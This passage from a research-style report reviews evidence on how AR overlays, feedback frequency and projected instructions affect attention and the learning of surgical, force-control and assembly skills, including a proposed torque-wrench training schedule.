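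It is uncertain whether switching an overlay on and off helps people notice things. Marcus and colleagues tested three overlays, one of which appeared only on demand. Four of its ten users noticed the clip, the same number as with a permanently displayed wire mesh.

### Evidence from patients

Researchers can't leave a screw in a patient to see whether the surgeon notices it, and clinical studies have mostly measured other things. In *Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery*, Nicolai, Tabernée Heijtmeijer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 studies of AR navigation in patients, focusing on accuracy and usability. They found that AR often reduced radiation exposure and sometimes shortened operations, but rated most of the evidence as very low certainty. Few of the studies measured usability with a standard questionnaire.

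The evidence is similar for operations through the nose to the base of the brain, which resemble Dixon's task. *The Role of Virtual and Augmented Reality in Transsphenoidal Surgical Approaches* describes a series of 165 patients in which AR was associated with better orientation and no harm to the workflow, and another of 15 patients in which the system scored 4.7 out of 5 for efficacy. Dixon's overlay group might have given good ratings too, since they got closer to the target and would not have known what they had failed to notice.

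A few randomised trials exist. In *Augmented reality visualization in brain lesions* (2021), Roethe, Rösler and colleagues compared 39 operations using a microscope with an overlay and 16 using conventional navigation. One of their measures was how often surgeons checked their position with a pointer. Such measures of checking are rare in real operations, although this one includes only the checks a surgeon decides to make.

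The best evidence for overlays so far comes from prostate surgery. Pan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, describes the RIDERS trial, which treated 133 patients. Some surgeons used an AI-driven three-dimensional overlay, while the others had to keep an MRI scan in mind as they worked. Surgeons using the overlay less often left cancer at the cut edge beside the nerves they were trying to preserve. Steps like this depend most on knowing exactly where a hidden edge lies. Only 82 patients reached the 12-month follow-up, so it is too early to say whether fewer cancers return or more patients recover function.

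Results for the liver are less impressive. In a retrospective comparison that Pan also reports, surgeons had to change their approach because they couldn't find the tumour in 6 of 212 operations without AR and in none of 33 with it. At the rate without AR, only about one such case would be expected in 33 operations, so finding none is weak evidence that AR helped. Operations with AR took about 10 per cent longer, and complications were unchanged. In another study, of 13 keyhole liver operations, surgeons preferred the overlays that blocked less of their view, but did not use any of them to guide the surgery.

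Whether the misses are true inattentional blindness affects how they might be prevented. Hults and colleagues argue that most of the medical experiments, including those on overlays, don't establish this, because participants may have half expected the objects or because the researchers used more than one. If surgeons miss things they know might be there, training and practice could help them divide their attention better. But tests of attention and memory hardly predict who notices a truly unexpected object, and Hults and colleagues doubt that training would make people much better at noticing one. They suggest having someone with a different task look as well.

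Operating theatres often already have an experienced assistant who, Hughes-Hallett points out, carries less mental load than the operating surgeon and may notice complications that the surgeon misses. But if the assistant's monitor shows the same overlay, it may draw both people's attention to the same places. A hospital could leave the overlay off the assistant's monitor at almost no cost. Repeating Dixon's experiment with pairs of surgeons could show whether this works.

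## Learning to produce a set force with feedback

The overlay experiments tested surgeons only while the guidance was on. Psychologists who study movement have for decades also tested people once the guidance is off, using simpler tasks such as moving a handle in exactly one second or pressing with a set force. Pressing with a set force is about as close as these experiments come to pulling a wrench to 5 N·m.

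### The guidance hypothesis

Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis in a 1984 review. A learner who is told after each attempt whether the force was too high or too low can correct the next one, and so improves quickly, but may come to depend on the feedback. Someone who always gets a reading has little reason to notice the pressure in the palm or the strain in the forearm, and so has nothing to judge the force by when the readings stop. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite write in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* that the hypothesis predicts feedback helps when people use it to reduce error and harms when they rely on it.

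People who get feedback on every attempt should do best during practice, but those who get less should do better in a retention test without feedback. An instructor who looks only at practice scores would therefore pick the method that is worse for retention.

Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, explain why feedback in training mattered to the US Army, which paid for their research. A soldier on a smoky battlefield often can't see whether a shot has hit, so training with perfect feedback could produce good scores on the range and poor shooting afterwards. Schmidt and Shapiro suspect that people who train with constant feedback never learn to detect their own errors, so they drift off target without noticing once the feedback is gone.

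Frequent feedback may also tempt people to correct errors that were only chance. Suppose a fitter who always aims at exactly 5 N·m produces pulls with a standard deviation of 0.3 N·m. If the fitter instead shifts the aim after each pull to cancel the full error of the last one, each pull varies with the previous pull's chance error as well as its own, and the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2, to about 0.42 N·m.

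### Early tests

When Salmoni and colleagues wrote their review, few experiments had included a retention test. In two that had, by Ho and Shea (1978) and by Johnson and colleagues (1981), everyone received feedback ten times while learning to move a handle to a set position. Some people received it on ten attempts in a row and others on one attempt in ten. The second group did worse during practice and better a day or so later, but they had also made ten times as many attempts.

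Schmidt and Shapiro removed that flaw. They asked 48 students to move a slide along a track in exactly 550 milliseconds, changing direction twice. Two groups each made 102 attempts, one hearing its time after every attempt and the other after every third. The group with less feedback improved more slowly. Two days later, without feedback, it made somewhat smaller errors overall than the other group, but the difference was not significant.

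They got a clearer result by holding feedback back and then giving all of it at once. Seventy-two students made 140 similar movements, aiming for one second, and saw a graph of their times after every attempt or after every 5, 10 or 15. The average error in practice rose from 22 milliseconds with a graph after every attempt to 52 with a graph after every fifteen. Ten minutes later the groups did about equally well. After two days the order had reversed, with errors of about 26 milliseconds in the best group and 51 in the worst. (One sentence of the report assigns these two figures the other way round, which contradicts the rest of the passage.)

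The groups differed in bias, the distance between a person's average force and the target, but hardly at all in scatter. If tightening works the same way, a fitter who can no longer see the readings will still pull consistently, but to the wrong torque.

The classic test of reduced feedback frequency, by Winstein and Schmidt (1990), grew out of work in the same laboratory on a harder task, moving a lever in a particular pattern. In *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) cite the test's first experiment as one in which feedback on every attempt did no harm. They also calculate, from a sample of 58 people, an effect size of 0.67 in favour of feedback on half the attempts. An effect size here is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

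### Experiments with force

Behrman, Vander Linden and Cauraugh (1992) had 16 older adults learn to vary a force over time, with feedback on either all or half of their attempts. Marschall and colleagues list an effect of 0.94 in favour of full feedback during practice, and of 0.94 in favour of reduced feedback in both later tests. With 16 people, an effect that only just reaches significance in a one-sided test has a size of 0.94. Marschall and colleagues probably used this value because the original article lacked the figures to calculate a better one. The direction of the effects fits the hypothesis, but their true size is unknown.

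In these experiments, feedback came after the attempt. A moving torque bar gives feedback during the pull, which is called concurrent feedback. *Reduced frequency of concurrent feedback* (1999), a Texas A&M University thesis, suggests that studies of feedback frequency disagree because a score given afterwards guides people only weakly. Its participants tried to reproduce a five-second curve of rising and falling force shown on a screen, and some saw their own force while they pressed.

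The live display guided people very well, but they did extremely poorly when it disappeared. Those who had seen it on fewer attempts depended on it less. In a journal article on what appear to be the same experiments, the first had 48 people and the second had 36. In the second, people learned better when they got both live feedback and a result afterwards on one attempt and neither on the next. The attempt without help may have made them use what the display had just taught them, though the design can't show that this was why they learned better.

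*Effect of visual feedback on learning of a 2:1 isometric bimanual coordination* is a reason not to generalise from this. People pressed with both hands in a two-to-one rhythm and saw feedback on all, half or none of their attempts. Those who saw it every time made smaller errors during practice, but the groups did not differ in the retention test. If feedback did not help people learn this task at all, its frequency could hardly matter. The explanation given in the paper is that the two hands are hard to uncouple when people press without moving.

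Physiotherapy students have to learn to press on a patient's lower back with about the force that an experienced therapist would use, and they can't see whether they have got it right. In *Objective concurrent feedback on force parameters improves performance of lumbar mobilisation*, 30 students practised on a fellow student in three sessions over two weeks, with their force displayed live on a computer screen. They became more accurate, but the skill declined rapidly over follow-up tests one week and three months later. All of them had the same kind of feedback, so the decline could be ordinary forgetting. Even so, it is a concern for anyone who trains fitters on a display and certifies them the same afternoon.

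Age may make little difference to how well people learn to produce a set force. In *Effects of age and content of augmented feedback on learning*, Van Dijk, Mulder and Hermens taught a set force to 30 people aged 20 to 35 and 30 aged 55 to 70, and found no difference between the groups in accuracy or consistency. Experience seems to help. In *Study of finger force variability*, untrained people without a live display did less well than physical therapists at tasks that involved holding a steady fingertip force.

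The wrench in Toulouse gave both kinds of feedback, a light bar during the pull and, with the paper method, a reading afterwards. It buzzed only once per pull, so the buzz presumably guides the hand less than a moving bar does. A slipping wrench is closer to the physical guidance that Winstein and colleagues tested, because the tool ends the pull. On the guidance hypothesis, people should learn the least about when to stop from using a slipping wrench, but that isn't a reason to avoid one, because they also need the skill least when they use it.

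### The size of the effect

Two analyses that combine the experiments give similar results. Marschall and colleagues included 40 studies. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, a later conference abstract, had usable data from 37 studies with 1,145 participants. Positive numbers in the table mean that results were better with reduced feedback.

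| Effect of reducing feedback | During practice | Test soon after | Test about a day later or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marschall and colleagues | −0.21 | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.22 |
| Conference abstract | not reported | 0.06 | 0.21 |

An effect of 0.21 is small. If fitters' average errors without feedback varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.5 N·m, the difference between the groups would be about 0.1 N·m. A randomly chosen person from the group with less feedback would do better than one from the other group about 56 per cent of the time.

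The second analysis also tested whether the benefit grows between an early and a late test, as many researchers assume. The difference between 0.06 and 0.21 was not statistically significant, so it isn't good evidence that the benefit grows, but it doesn't show that timing is irrelevant either.

Even 0.21 may be too high, because experiments that find no effect often don't report the numbers a meta-analysis needs. Marschall and colleagues checked this by counting results as well as averaging them. In late retention tests, 15 of the 25 studies they could include favoured reduced feedback, compared with only 4 of the 23 they had to leave out for lack of data. If the other 19 excluded studies had true effects of zero, adding them to the 21 results behind the 0.22 would lower the average to about 0.12. This is a rough guess, because a study with a non-significant result could still have a small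 true benefit or harm.

The conference abstract describes the same problem. Most of the 74 eligible articles lacked data, so the researchers emailed the authors and, where that failed, read values off published graphs. They still ended up with half as many studies as eligible articles.

The small samples in the 37 studies, which averaged 31 participants, make this problem worse. If the true effect is 0.21, an experiment of that size has less than a one in ten chance of finding a significant difference, and any significant difference it finds will greatly overestimate the effect. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2025) estimated that this chance averaged only 6 per cent in studies of motivation and motor learning, a neighbouring field. A reliable test of an effect of 0.21 would need about 350 people in each group.

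The average also covers very different tasks. Marschall and colleagues found a benefit of 0.38 in late tests of laboratory tasks but no consistent pattern in sports. With more than 90 practice attempts, the benefit in late tests was 0.55. Golfers can see where the ball stopped without being told, but a screw tightened to 5 N·m looks the same as one tightened to 6. Tightening resembles the laboratory tasks in this respect, and a fitter makes far more than 90 pulls. However, the benefit in late tests was about as large in the weaker studies (0.27) as in the whole sample, and the better studies showed no significant benefit.

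Their paper is also inconsistent about the kind of learning needed to pull a wrench to a new torque. This learning means adjusting the strength of a familiar movement, which researchers call parameter learning. The abstract lists parameter learning among the conditions for the effect, but the results section reports no significant effect for it alone.

Marschall and colleagues also question the explanation. People who practised with constant feedback have never done the task without it, so some of their errors may come from the change in conditions and disappear after a few attempts. In a factory, a fitter who only needs to get used to working without feedback could warm up on a few spare screws, but one who never learned the feel of 5 N·m would need retraining.

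### Where frequent feedback helps

Some complex movements seem to require a lot of feedback. *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* (Wulf, Shea and Matschiner, 1998) studied slalom movements on a ski simulator. The researchers had eight people practise for six days to find out what distinguishes an expert's movement, then gave learners feedback about it. Frequent feedback helped. A beginner may not know which of many sensations to attend to, so a display that points to the right one can teach them something they would not have found alone.

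Sound can work in the same way. *More Feedback Is Better than Less* tested people learning an unfamiliar way to coordinate their arm joints, with sounds that tracked the movement. The group that heard the sounds on every attempt remembered the pattern better, both immediately and later, than the group that heard them on half. This contradicts the simple version of the claim that live feedback creates dependence. The sounds may have helped because they described the movement while leaving people's eyes free, but the experiment varied only how often people heard them.

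People can also fail to learn when they get too little feedback. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, a 2024 balance study, supports the guidance hypothesis in that people who got feedback on 67 per cent of attempts improved and people who got it on all attempts did not. But a group that got feedback on 33 per cent of attempts didn't improve significantly either. Even long practice may teach little without readings, as with the machine users in Chemnitz who clamped by feel.

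No experiment since 2025 appears to have repeated the force studies, though several test related ideas:

| Study | Finding | Bearing on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| *Divergent effects of pitch feedback on online and offline motor sequence learning* | Groups trained with different tones did equally well without tones and differed again when the tones returned | The gain depended on the feedback, but its loss left nobody worse than the others |
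| *Real-time visual feedback on dynamic postural stability modulates performance and strategy* | Only one type of live balance display left an improvement five minutes after its removal | What the display measures matters as well as how often people see it |
| *Self-controlled and low-frequency KP feedback enhances gymnastics skill learning* | Low-frequency feedback did better, but letting learners control their feedback had a larger indirect effect | Part of the benefit may come from motivation |
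| *A Study on the Effects of Different Self‐Controlled Feedback Methods* | A day later, feedback had helped with complex table tennis serves but not significantly with simple ones | Simple skills may need less feedback; the study did not compare frequencies |

The tone experiment is the most instructive for guided work. People trained with tones that matched their movements scored about 46 per cent when the tones returned, compared with about 38 per cent in the other groups. A factory that tested its fitters only while they wore the headset would record a similar gain as skill.

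### Error bands, fading and delay

Trainers can reduce feedback by setting an error band, so that learners get a reading only when they miss the target by more than a set amount. Learners who know this rule can take silence to mean that the attempt was good enough. Marschall and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Goodwin and Meeuwsen in which people made 100 golf putts. One group heard the result every time, and another only when they were more than 10 per cent off. For a third group the band shrank from 20 to 5 per cent, and for a fourth it grew from 0 to 20 per cent. The group that heard every result did best in practice, but the group with the fixed 10 per cent band did best in the later tests.

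Marschall and colleagues recommend error bands for most training. One weakness of these bands is that they don't correct small biases. With a band from 4.5 to 5.5 N·m, a fitter who settles at 5.4 will get no feedback and will keep applying that torque.

Faded feedback starts out frequent and becomes rarer, because beginners need the most correction. The evidence for it is mixed. Chen, in *High Contextual Interference and Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results (KR)*, compared fading with evenly spread feedback on a task in which people had to anticipate when to respond. Evenly spread feedback on 30 per cent of attempts worked best.

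Delayed feedback comes some seconds after an attempt, or after several attempts, as with Schmidt and Shapiro's graphs. The delay gives learners time to judge their own performance before they get the feedback. In 1978, Hogan and Yanowitz found that people who had to guess their error before hearing it kept up their performance when feedback stopped, while others got worse. But the guessers kept guessing during the test, which may have kept them attentive. When Schmidt and Shapiro tested everyone under the same conditions, guessing made no significant difference ten minutes after practice. *Effects of augmented feedback delay on neural correlates of feedback processing* (2026) found that delay changes how the brain responds to feedback, but did not test long-term learning.

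Unlike the late reading in the Toulouse headset, a delay after the pull can't damage the screw.

### Practising 5 N·m

Nobody seems to have tested these schedules with a torque wrench, so applying them to one means extrapolating from experiments with handles, levers and force sensors. A trial could use a practice fixture that can't be damaged and records the highest torque of each pull, with the wrench silent and its light bar covered. The schedule below gradually withdraws the readings over 100 pulls.

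| Pulls | When the trainee sees the torque | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | After every pull | 20 |
| 21–50 | After every second pull | 15 |
| 51–80 | After every third pull | 10 |
| 81–100 | After every fifth pull | 4 |

The trainee sees a total of 49 readings. After each pull, the trainee waits about four seconds, guesses the torque aloud, and then sees the reading if one is due. Someone who guesses 5.0 and reads 5.6 learns that the pull was too hard and that it felt lighter than it was. Guessing takes almost no effort, so it is worth including despite the weak evidence.

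With an error band from 4.5 to 5.5 N·m, trainees would see a reading only when a pull fell outside the band, so feedback would become less frequent as they improved, without a timetable. If a trainee's pulls average 5 N·m with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 32 in 100 will produce a reading. Once the standard deviation is down to 0.3, only about 10 in 100 will. A slow learner therefore gets more help than a quick one. The instructor could also show the average of every 20 pulls, to catch a trainee who has settled at 5.4 N·m, which is inside the band but above the target.

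The retention test would come at least two days later and consist of 20 pulls without readings. The instructor should record the average and the scatter separately, because a trainee who always reaches 5.6 needs to correct a consistent error, while one who ranges from 4 to 6 needs more practice. Repeating the test after three months would show whether the skill fades as it did in the physiotherapy students.

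A company would have enough trainees to run only some of the comparisons. If removing the live torque bar during training has a large effect, say 0.8 standard deviations, about 25 trainees per group would usually be enough to detect it. Comparing a reading on every pull with a faded schedule could take 350 per group, more than most training departments will ever have. Those departments would do better to cover the bar on some practice pulls and keep whichever schedule the instructors find easiest to run.

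## Assembly workers after the instructions are removed

A fitter who has learned to stop tightening a screw at 5 N·m still has to know which screw comes next. Instructions shown in a headset or by a projector give the order and position of every part, so by Bainbridge's reasoning, people should fail to remember these once the instructions are removed. In some experiments, people trained this way do work more slowly or make more mistakes without the instructions. The effect seems to depend largely on how long they practised and whether they were trying to learn.

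### Learning a model by heart

In *Augmented Reality Training for Industrial Assembly Work*, Büttner, Prilla and Röcker (2020) taught people to build a 24-part pneumatic model from a construction kit in 23 steps. Some had a personal trainer and some a paper manual. Others worked under a projector that lit up the next box of parts in green, showed where the part went and played a video of the step. After a mistake, it showed a red frame and a message explaining the error. An assistant watched the bench and controlled the projections, so there were no tracking failures like those in Toulouse.

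The 24 people in the analysis, most of them from a university, trained until they could build the model without help. Training took about 40 minutes with each method. A day later they built the model once unaided, and anyone who made a mistake trained again. They took the final unaided test a week after the first session.

| Average per person | Trainer (8 people) | Projection (9) | Paper (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
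| Errors after one day | 0.9 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Errors left in the finished model that day | 0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Extra training that day | 2 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Errors after one week | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

After one day, the people with a trainer made significantly fewer errors than the others. The difference between the projection and paper groups was not significant, but a study would need about 180 people per group to detect a difference of that size reliably.

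After a week, the three groups did about equally well. Büttner and colleagues conclude that once people have learned an assembly properly, the training method makes no difference to long-term recall. Their design supports a narrower claim, because the people who had forgotten the most after a day got the most extra practice. Five of the eight people taught by a trainer made no mistakes on the second day, so they got no extra practice, and the trainer group's average then rose from 0.9 errors to 2.8. Without the extra practice, the projection group might well have stayed behind.

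The analysis also leaves out two people who had misread the paper manual and learned the assembly wrong, and one who failed to learn the model with the projector in the 90 minutes allowed. The projector would have corrected the two misreadings at once, and Büttner and colleagues consider this immediate correction its main advantage over paper.

Büttner and colleagues had told the participants to learn the assembly by heart, which gave them a good reason to stop relying on the projector. They could switch off first the video, then the lights on the boxes, and finally everything except the error messages. Their training ended only when they had built the model with just the error messages on and had not triggered any. A worker who has to meet a quota has no such reason to turn the help off, so people may remember less after ordinary guided work than they did in this experiment.

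### Slower without the glasses

In *Seeing the Bigger Picture?*, Wuttke, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) found a clearer drawback in a manufacturing plant. According to the Technical University of Munich's press release on the experiment, *Employees with AR glasses work faster but do not fully internalize tasks*, 50 people learned two new tasks in the production of electronic devices, half with AR glasses and half with paper instructions. Everyone then repeated the tasks without either.

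With instructions, the people using glasses needed 43.8 per cent less time than the people using paper on the harder task, but only about 15 per cent less on the simple one. After the instructions were removed, the glasses group needed 23 per cent more time than the paper group on the harder task. The paper group also kept improving faster, and company experts found its suggestions for improving the process more useful.

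Whether the glasses save time overall therefore depends on how long people keep them. If the paper group takes 10 minutes per device with instructions and 5 without, then by these percentages the AR group takes about 5.6 minutes with instructions and 6.2 without. The AR group saves 4.4 minutes on each guided device and loses nearly 1.2 on each unguided one, so the time saved on one guided device is lost after about four unguided ones. A plant that never takes the glasses away avoids this loss, but one that uses them only for training will soon be slower overall than with paper, unless the AR group catches up.

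Wuttke compares the glasses to satellite navigation, which gets drivers through a new city without teaching them the way. That is plausible, though the AR group may also have learned less because it finished the guided rounds sooner and so spent less time on the task. The Technical University of Munich mentions no break between the guided and unaided rounds, so the unaided test may have come too soon to show what people remember after several days.

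The loss was much smaller in *Evaluating learning approaches for product assembly* (Wilschut, Könemann and colleagues, 2019). In that study, 24 novices learned to build two products from either AR instructions or instructions on a display, then built them again without instructions. The AR group's time rose by 19.2 per cent, but only on the first product, and the quality of its work did not change. A brief slowdown like this may come from the change in conditions, as Marschall and colleagues suspect happens when feedback stops. That change can't explain why the AR group in Wuttke's experiment also improved more slowly afterwards.

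Wilschut and colleagues gave some novices their instructions six steps at a time. These novices found the learning harder but reported a lower workload when they later rebuilt the products from memory. The researchers advise against giving novices so many steps at once. The extra effort might still be worthwhile in plants where workers are expected to manage without instructions, but it did not improve the quality of the novices' unaided work.

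In *WeldAR* (2026), beginners learned to weld with either AR guidance or a video, took a test without assistance, then trained with the other method and were tested again. Those who had trained with AR did significantly better on the first test, mainly because they controlled the angle and speed of the weld better. The second test is harder to interpret because everyone had used both methods by then.

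The kind of guidance may explain the difference. A beginner can't easily tell that they are holding a welding torch at the wrong angle, and a video can't detect the mistake. Guidance on the angle gives them information about their own movement, which they can learn to connect with how the movement feels. An arrow over the next part gives them information they would otherwise have to remember. If this is right, AR should help people more with learning how to carry out a step than with learning which step comes next. A study could test this by teaching both in one task, for example the order of a set of welds and the torch angle for each, and scoring them separately afterwards.

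### A repair repeated after four weeks

Even after a longer gap, a test doesn't measure what people remember if they still have their instructions. In *Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays*, Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso (2025) had apprentices at a training centre in Zaragoza repair windscreens damaged by stone chips. Of the 23 apprentices analysed, 11 read the instructions on smart glasses and 12 on a smartphone. The glasses showed text on a small screen and did not mark anything on the windscreen. Four weeks later, everyone repeated the repair with the device they had used before.

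| | Smartphone | Smart glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first repair | 47.9 min | 49.4 min |
| Time four weeks later | 40.1 min | 34.9 min |
| Quality of the first repair, out of 25 | 15.9 | 19.2 |
| Quality four weeks later | 19.3 | 16.6 |

The apprentices had no access to the app between the two repairs and didn't know they would have to repeat the task. Both groups were faster the second time, so they had evidently remembered something, but nobody knows how they would have done without the instructions. Having them repair a second damaged windscreen without the device would have shown this.

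The groups' ranking on quality also reversed. The glasses group did better work at first and worse work later, though only the early difference was significant. Gürerk and colleagues suspect that the glasses group lost some focus as they sped up. In the second round, those in the group who took longer tended to do better work, but the evidence for this is weak. Judged by repair times alone, the glasses would have looked like a clear success.

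### Six hundred engine starters

Funk let people practise for far longer. At a German car manufacturer, three workers with at least a year's experience of assembling engine starters and three who had never assembled one took turns on a new production line, which had three linked workstations and 44 steps in total. Each group worked with projected instructions for three days, assembling for six hours a day. The inexperienced workers then worked without the instructions for three days, and the experienced workers for two. Judging by the number of steps the system recorded, each group built nearly 600 starters with the projected instructions.

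| | With projection | Afterwards, without |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced: time per starter | 109 s | 74 s |
| Experienced: errors | 0 | 0 |
| Inexperienced: time per starter | 114 s | 89 s |
| Inexperienced: errors | 5 | 0 |

The inexperienced workers had clearly learned the job. They had repeated the same steps for three days, whereas people in Büttner's projection group had built their model only seven or eight times on the first day. Three days was apparently enough to learn the steps, whether or not the workers had tried to. So guidance from the start doesn't necessarily lead to never-skilling, at least when people build the same product hundreds of times.

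Funk concludes that projecting instructions continuously slows down both groups. The times alone don't establish this, because the days without projection always came second, when everyone had had more practice. Even the experienced workers had to get used to the new line. Each group also had only three people, and because the workstations were linked, a slow worker held up the other two.

However, the workers' accounts make some slowing plausible. The cameras couldn't detect very small parts, so the workers had to press a foot pedal to move on from those steps. They also had to watch the colours to avoid setting off a red light, which sometimes came on when they had done nothing wrong. One worker described it as working twice as much. *Evaluating Digital Work Instructions with Augmented Reality versus Paper-based Documents* (2023), an earlier study, also suggests that AR can slow people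 down once they know a task. In that study, people without AR did better than people with it after more than 13 repetitions.

### When experienced workers still benefit

Guidance can still be useful to experienced workers. In *New Workers or New Tasks* (Fan et al., 2026), 34 professional naval maintenance workers completed a total of 3,128 subtasks, some with AR and others with instructions on a desktop computer. AR was associated with shorter completion times, particularly for inexperienced workers and when people switched from one type of task to another. Inexperienced workers also found the tasks easier with AR, while experienced workers reported no significant difference.

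Switching between tasks helps explain why this differs from Funk's results. Someone who builds the same starter all day soon stops needing the instructions, but a mechanic who moves between different kinds of equipment has to look things up even after years in the trade, and may save time if the answer appears next to the part. Years of experience may therefore matter less than how recently a person has done the particular task. The comparisons also differed, since the naval workers without AR still had instructions to consult, while Funk's workers had none.

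Experienced workers seem to share this view. Van den Bergh and Alonso Luis (2025), in *Visualizing a Digital Twin for Operators in High-Mix Low-Volume Manufacturing*, tested AR outlines of parts with six employees of a manufacturing company, over half of whom had assembled products for more than 15 years. Some wanted to use the outlines mainly for new assemblies. One worked out a different order of steps, which a system that enforces a fixed order would have treated as a mistake, and still achieved a good result.

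Fan and colleagues recommend AR for introducing inexperienced workers to a task if the workers will still have AR later. For people who will have to work independently, they recommend more thorough training with written instructions. Wuttke's results support this advice, but the naval experiment itself compared two kinds of instructions and did not test people working without instructions.

### Never-skilling, slowed experts and skill loss

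It is easy to read all of these results as signs of the same decline, but they call for different remedies.

Wuttke's experiment comes closest to showing never-skilling. The people with glasses were new to the task, and without instructions they did worse than people who had learned it from paper. They could still do the job, so they had learned it, but less well. The remedy is to change the training or give people more practice before they have to work without instructions.

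The projector may slow experts without reducing their skill, because it adds steps such as pressing a pedal or waiting for the next outline. Their speed should return as soon as it is off. If the projector slowed Funk's experienced workers, these extra steps are probably the reason. The 35 seconds they gained per starter would then come partly from practice and partly from no longer having to do the extra steps.

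None of these experiments could show skill loss, because none measured experienced workers unaided both before and after a period of guidance. Funk's experienced workers made no errors with the projector off, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody had timed them on the new line before the projector came on. Three days is also very little time to lose a skill learned over a year.

A plant could find out fairly cheaply whether its workers lose skill when they follow projected instructions. It could time them for a day before installing the projector and again six months later with the projector off, and compare them with a second line that never had one.

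### Three levels of guidance

A system can give partial instructions instead of full instructions or none. In *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance*, Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues (2026) compared three levels of instruction at Fraunhofer Italia, a research institute in Bolzano. Eight employees with no assembly experience repeatedly put together and took apart a pneumatic piston while a camera above the bench tracked their hands.

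With full guidance, the display highlighted the next part, showed where to place it and played a video of an expert. Partial guidance was a table that listed the steps, marked the current one and showed whether each had passed. People in the condition without guidance still had some help, because the display named the current stage and turned green or red at the end of it.

People moved most smoothly with full guidance, making fewer jerks and fewer brief stops. On a combined measure of movement quality, they scored 0.27 points lower with partial guidance and 0.42 points lower with none. These points have no everyday meaning, and the smoother movement came with no detected difference in speed or failures. After adjustment for practice, people without guidance could have been between about 11 per cent faster and 12 per cent slower than with full guidance, so a large difference in speed is unlikely.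 They failed 11 stages with full guidance, nine with partial guidance and nine with none.

The failure counts are not entirely reliable because they come from the software's own checks. Its check of the piston rod's orientation was correct for only 28.5 per cent of the test images, although there were only three possible answers. Some people may have had to repeat a step they had done correctly.

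Delphin and colleagues mention the guidance hypothesis as a reason for comparing levels of guidance, but they did not test retention. Each person alternated between all three levels, so whatever they learned with full guidance also helped them in the trials without it. A retention test at the end could not have shown which level taught them most, because that would require each person to train at only one level.

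Five of the eight participants preferred partial guidance for learning, and five would have wanted full guidance to relearn the task from scratch. For daily use, four preferred no guidance, three partial and one full. Similarly, most of Funk's workers did not want the projector every day but liked the idea of learning new tasks with it, and they thought one day would have been enough instead of three. These preferences are a reason to let people reduce the guidance, since workers who find it annoying may stop paying attention to it. But the preferences are poor evidence of what helps people learn, because practice that goes smoothly often feels more useful than it is.

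### Reducing guidance as skill grows

If guidance helps beginners and gets in the way later, a system should provide less of it as people improve. Funk tried to automate this for the engine starters. At first, workers saw outlines and videos. When they picked wrong parts less than 15 per cent of the time, the system removed the videos, and below 5 per cent it removed the outlines too, leaving only error messages. After an error, the system went back one level for that step.

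The system hardly ever reached the last level, where the projection went dark. The inexperienced workers completed only 2 per cent of their steps there and the experienced workers 7 per cent, even though the experienced workers left no errors in the finished starters. The low figures were partly due to the cameras. When a worker reached across the bench with the right arm for a part on the left, the system registered a pick from every bin the arm passed over and counted these picks as errors. The dark projection also confused people, and at least one worker thought the system had crashed.

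Both faults seem fixable. A small light could show that the system is still on, and a quality inspector's count of errors in finished starters would be a better measure of skill than the path of a worker's arm. But errors in finished products are rare and are found late, so a system that relied on them alone would be slow to detect when a beginner needed more help.

Other adaptive systems have done better. Westerfield, Mitrovic and Billinghurst used AR to teach people to assemble computer motherboards, and Büttner and colleagues report that tests before and after training showed the benefit of adapting the instructions to each learner. The study did not compare AR with conventional training. *AdapTutAR*, by Huang and colleagues and discussed in *Guided Reality* (2025), showed that a system can adjust its guidance to a user's expertise in real time. Verstraete, Geurts and Wijnants (2025) evaluated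 adaptive assembly training in virtual reality in *Does One-Size Training Fit All?* and also see potential in it. These studies do not settle whether workers remember more weeks later if their guidance faded than if it stayed on until the last day.

Letting learners set the level of guidance themselves avoids having to measure their skill. Büttner's participants did this, and most reached the silent mode within the first session. But everyone with the projector could choose, so the experiment can't show whether choosing helped. Workers who aren't trying to learn might leave all the guidance switched on.

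Guidance can also disappear within a step. In *Enhancing User Performance and Human Factors through Visual Guidance*, Pietschmann, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) had 29 people build a toy car from instructions on a virtual screen. Two of the three groups also saw arrows and three-dimensional images of the parts, and for one of these groups the images vanished when a hand came within 10 centimetres. That group was significantly faster than both of the others, but both groups with images made more mistakes than the group with only the screen. The researchers made the images vanish to give people a clear view, not to help them remember the steps, and did not test whether they remembered them.

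*From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026) describes a fixed three-phase schedule for training people in cardiopulmonary resuscitation. In the first phase, trainees see feedback on every chest compression, and air pressure in the equipment corrects their rhythm and depth. In the second, the feedback appears only when rhythm or depth goes wrong and fades once the compressions are stable again. An assembly system could similarly show an outline only when a worker hesitates or reaches for the wrong part.

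Several other ideas for assembly are still only proposals. Wuttke suggests that AR glasses could ask workers targeted questions, or that instructions could contain deliberate imperfections to make people think. These imperfections would have to be harmless or confined to practice parts, or the plant would have to scrap the products people trained on. *From Following to Understanding* explores prompts that encourage people to reflect on the principles behind a task. Van den Bergh and Alonso Luis propose apps that guide people when they need it and check the result instead of enforcing every step.

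A trial of any of these schemes should give everyone the same number of guided assemblies, so that a faster group doesn't get less practice. One group could keep full guidance throughout, another could lose the videos after five assemblies and the outlines after ten, and a third could choose for itself. Everyone would then build the product unaided a week later, with no training in between. They would do it again the next day, to separate people who had forgotten the assembly from people who only needed one attempt to get used to working without the projector.

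## Pilots' manual flying skills

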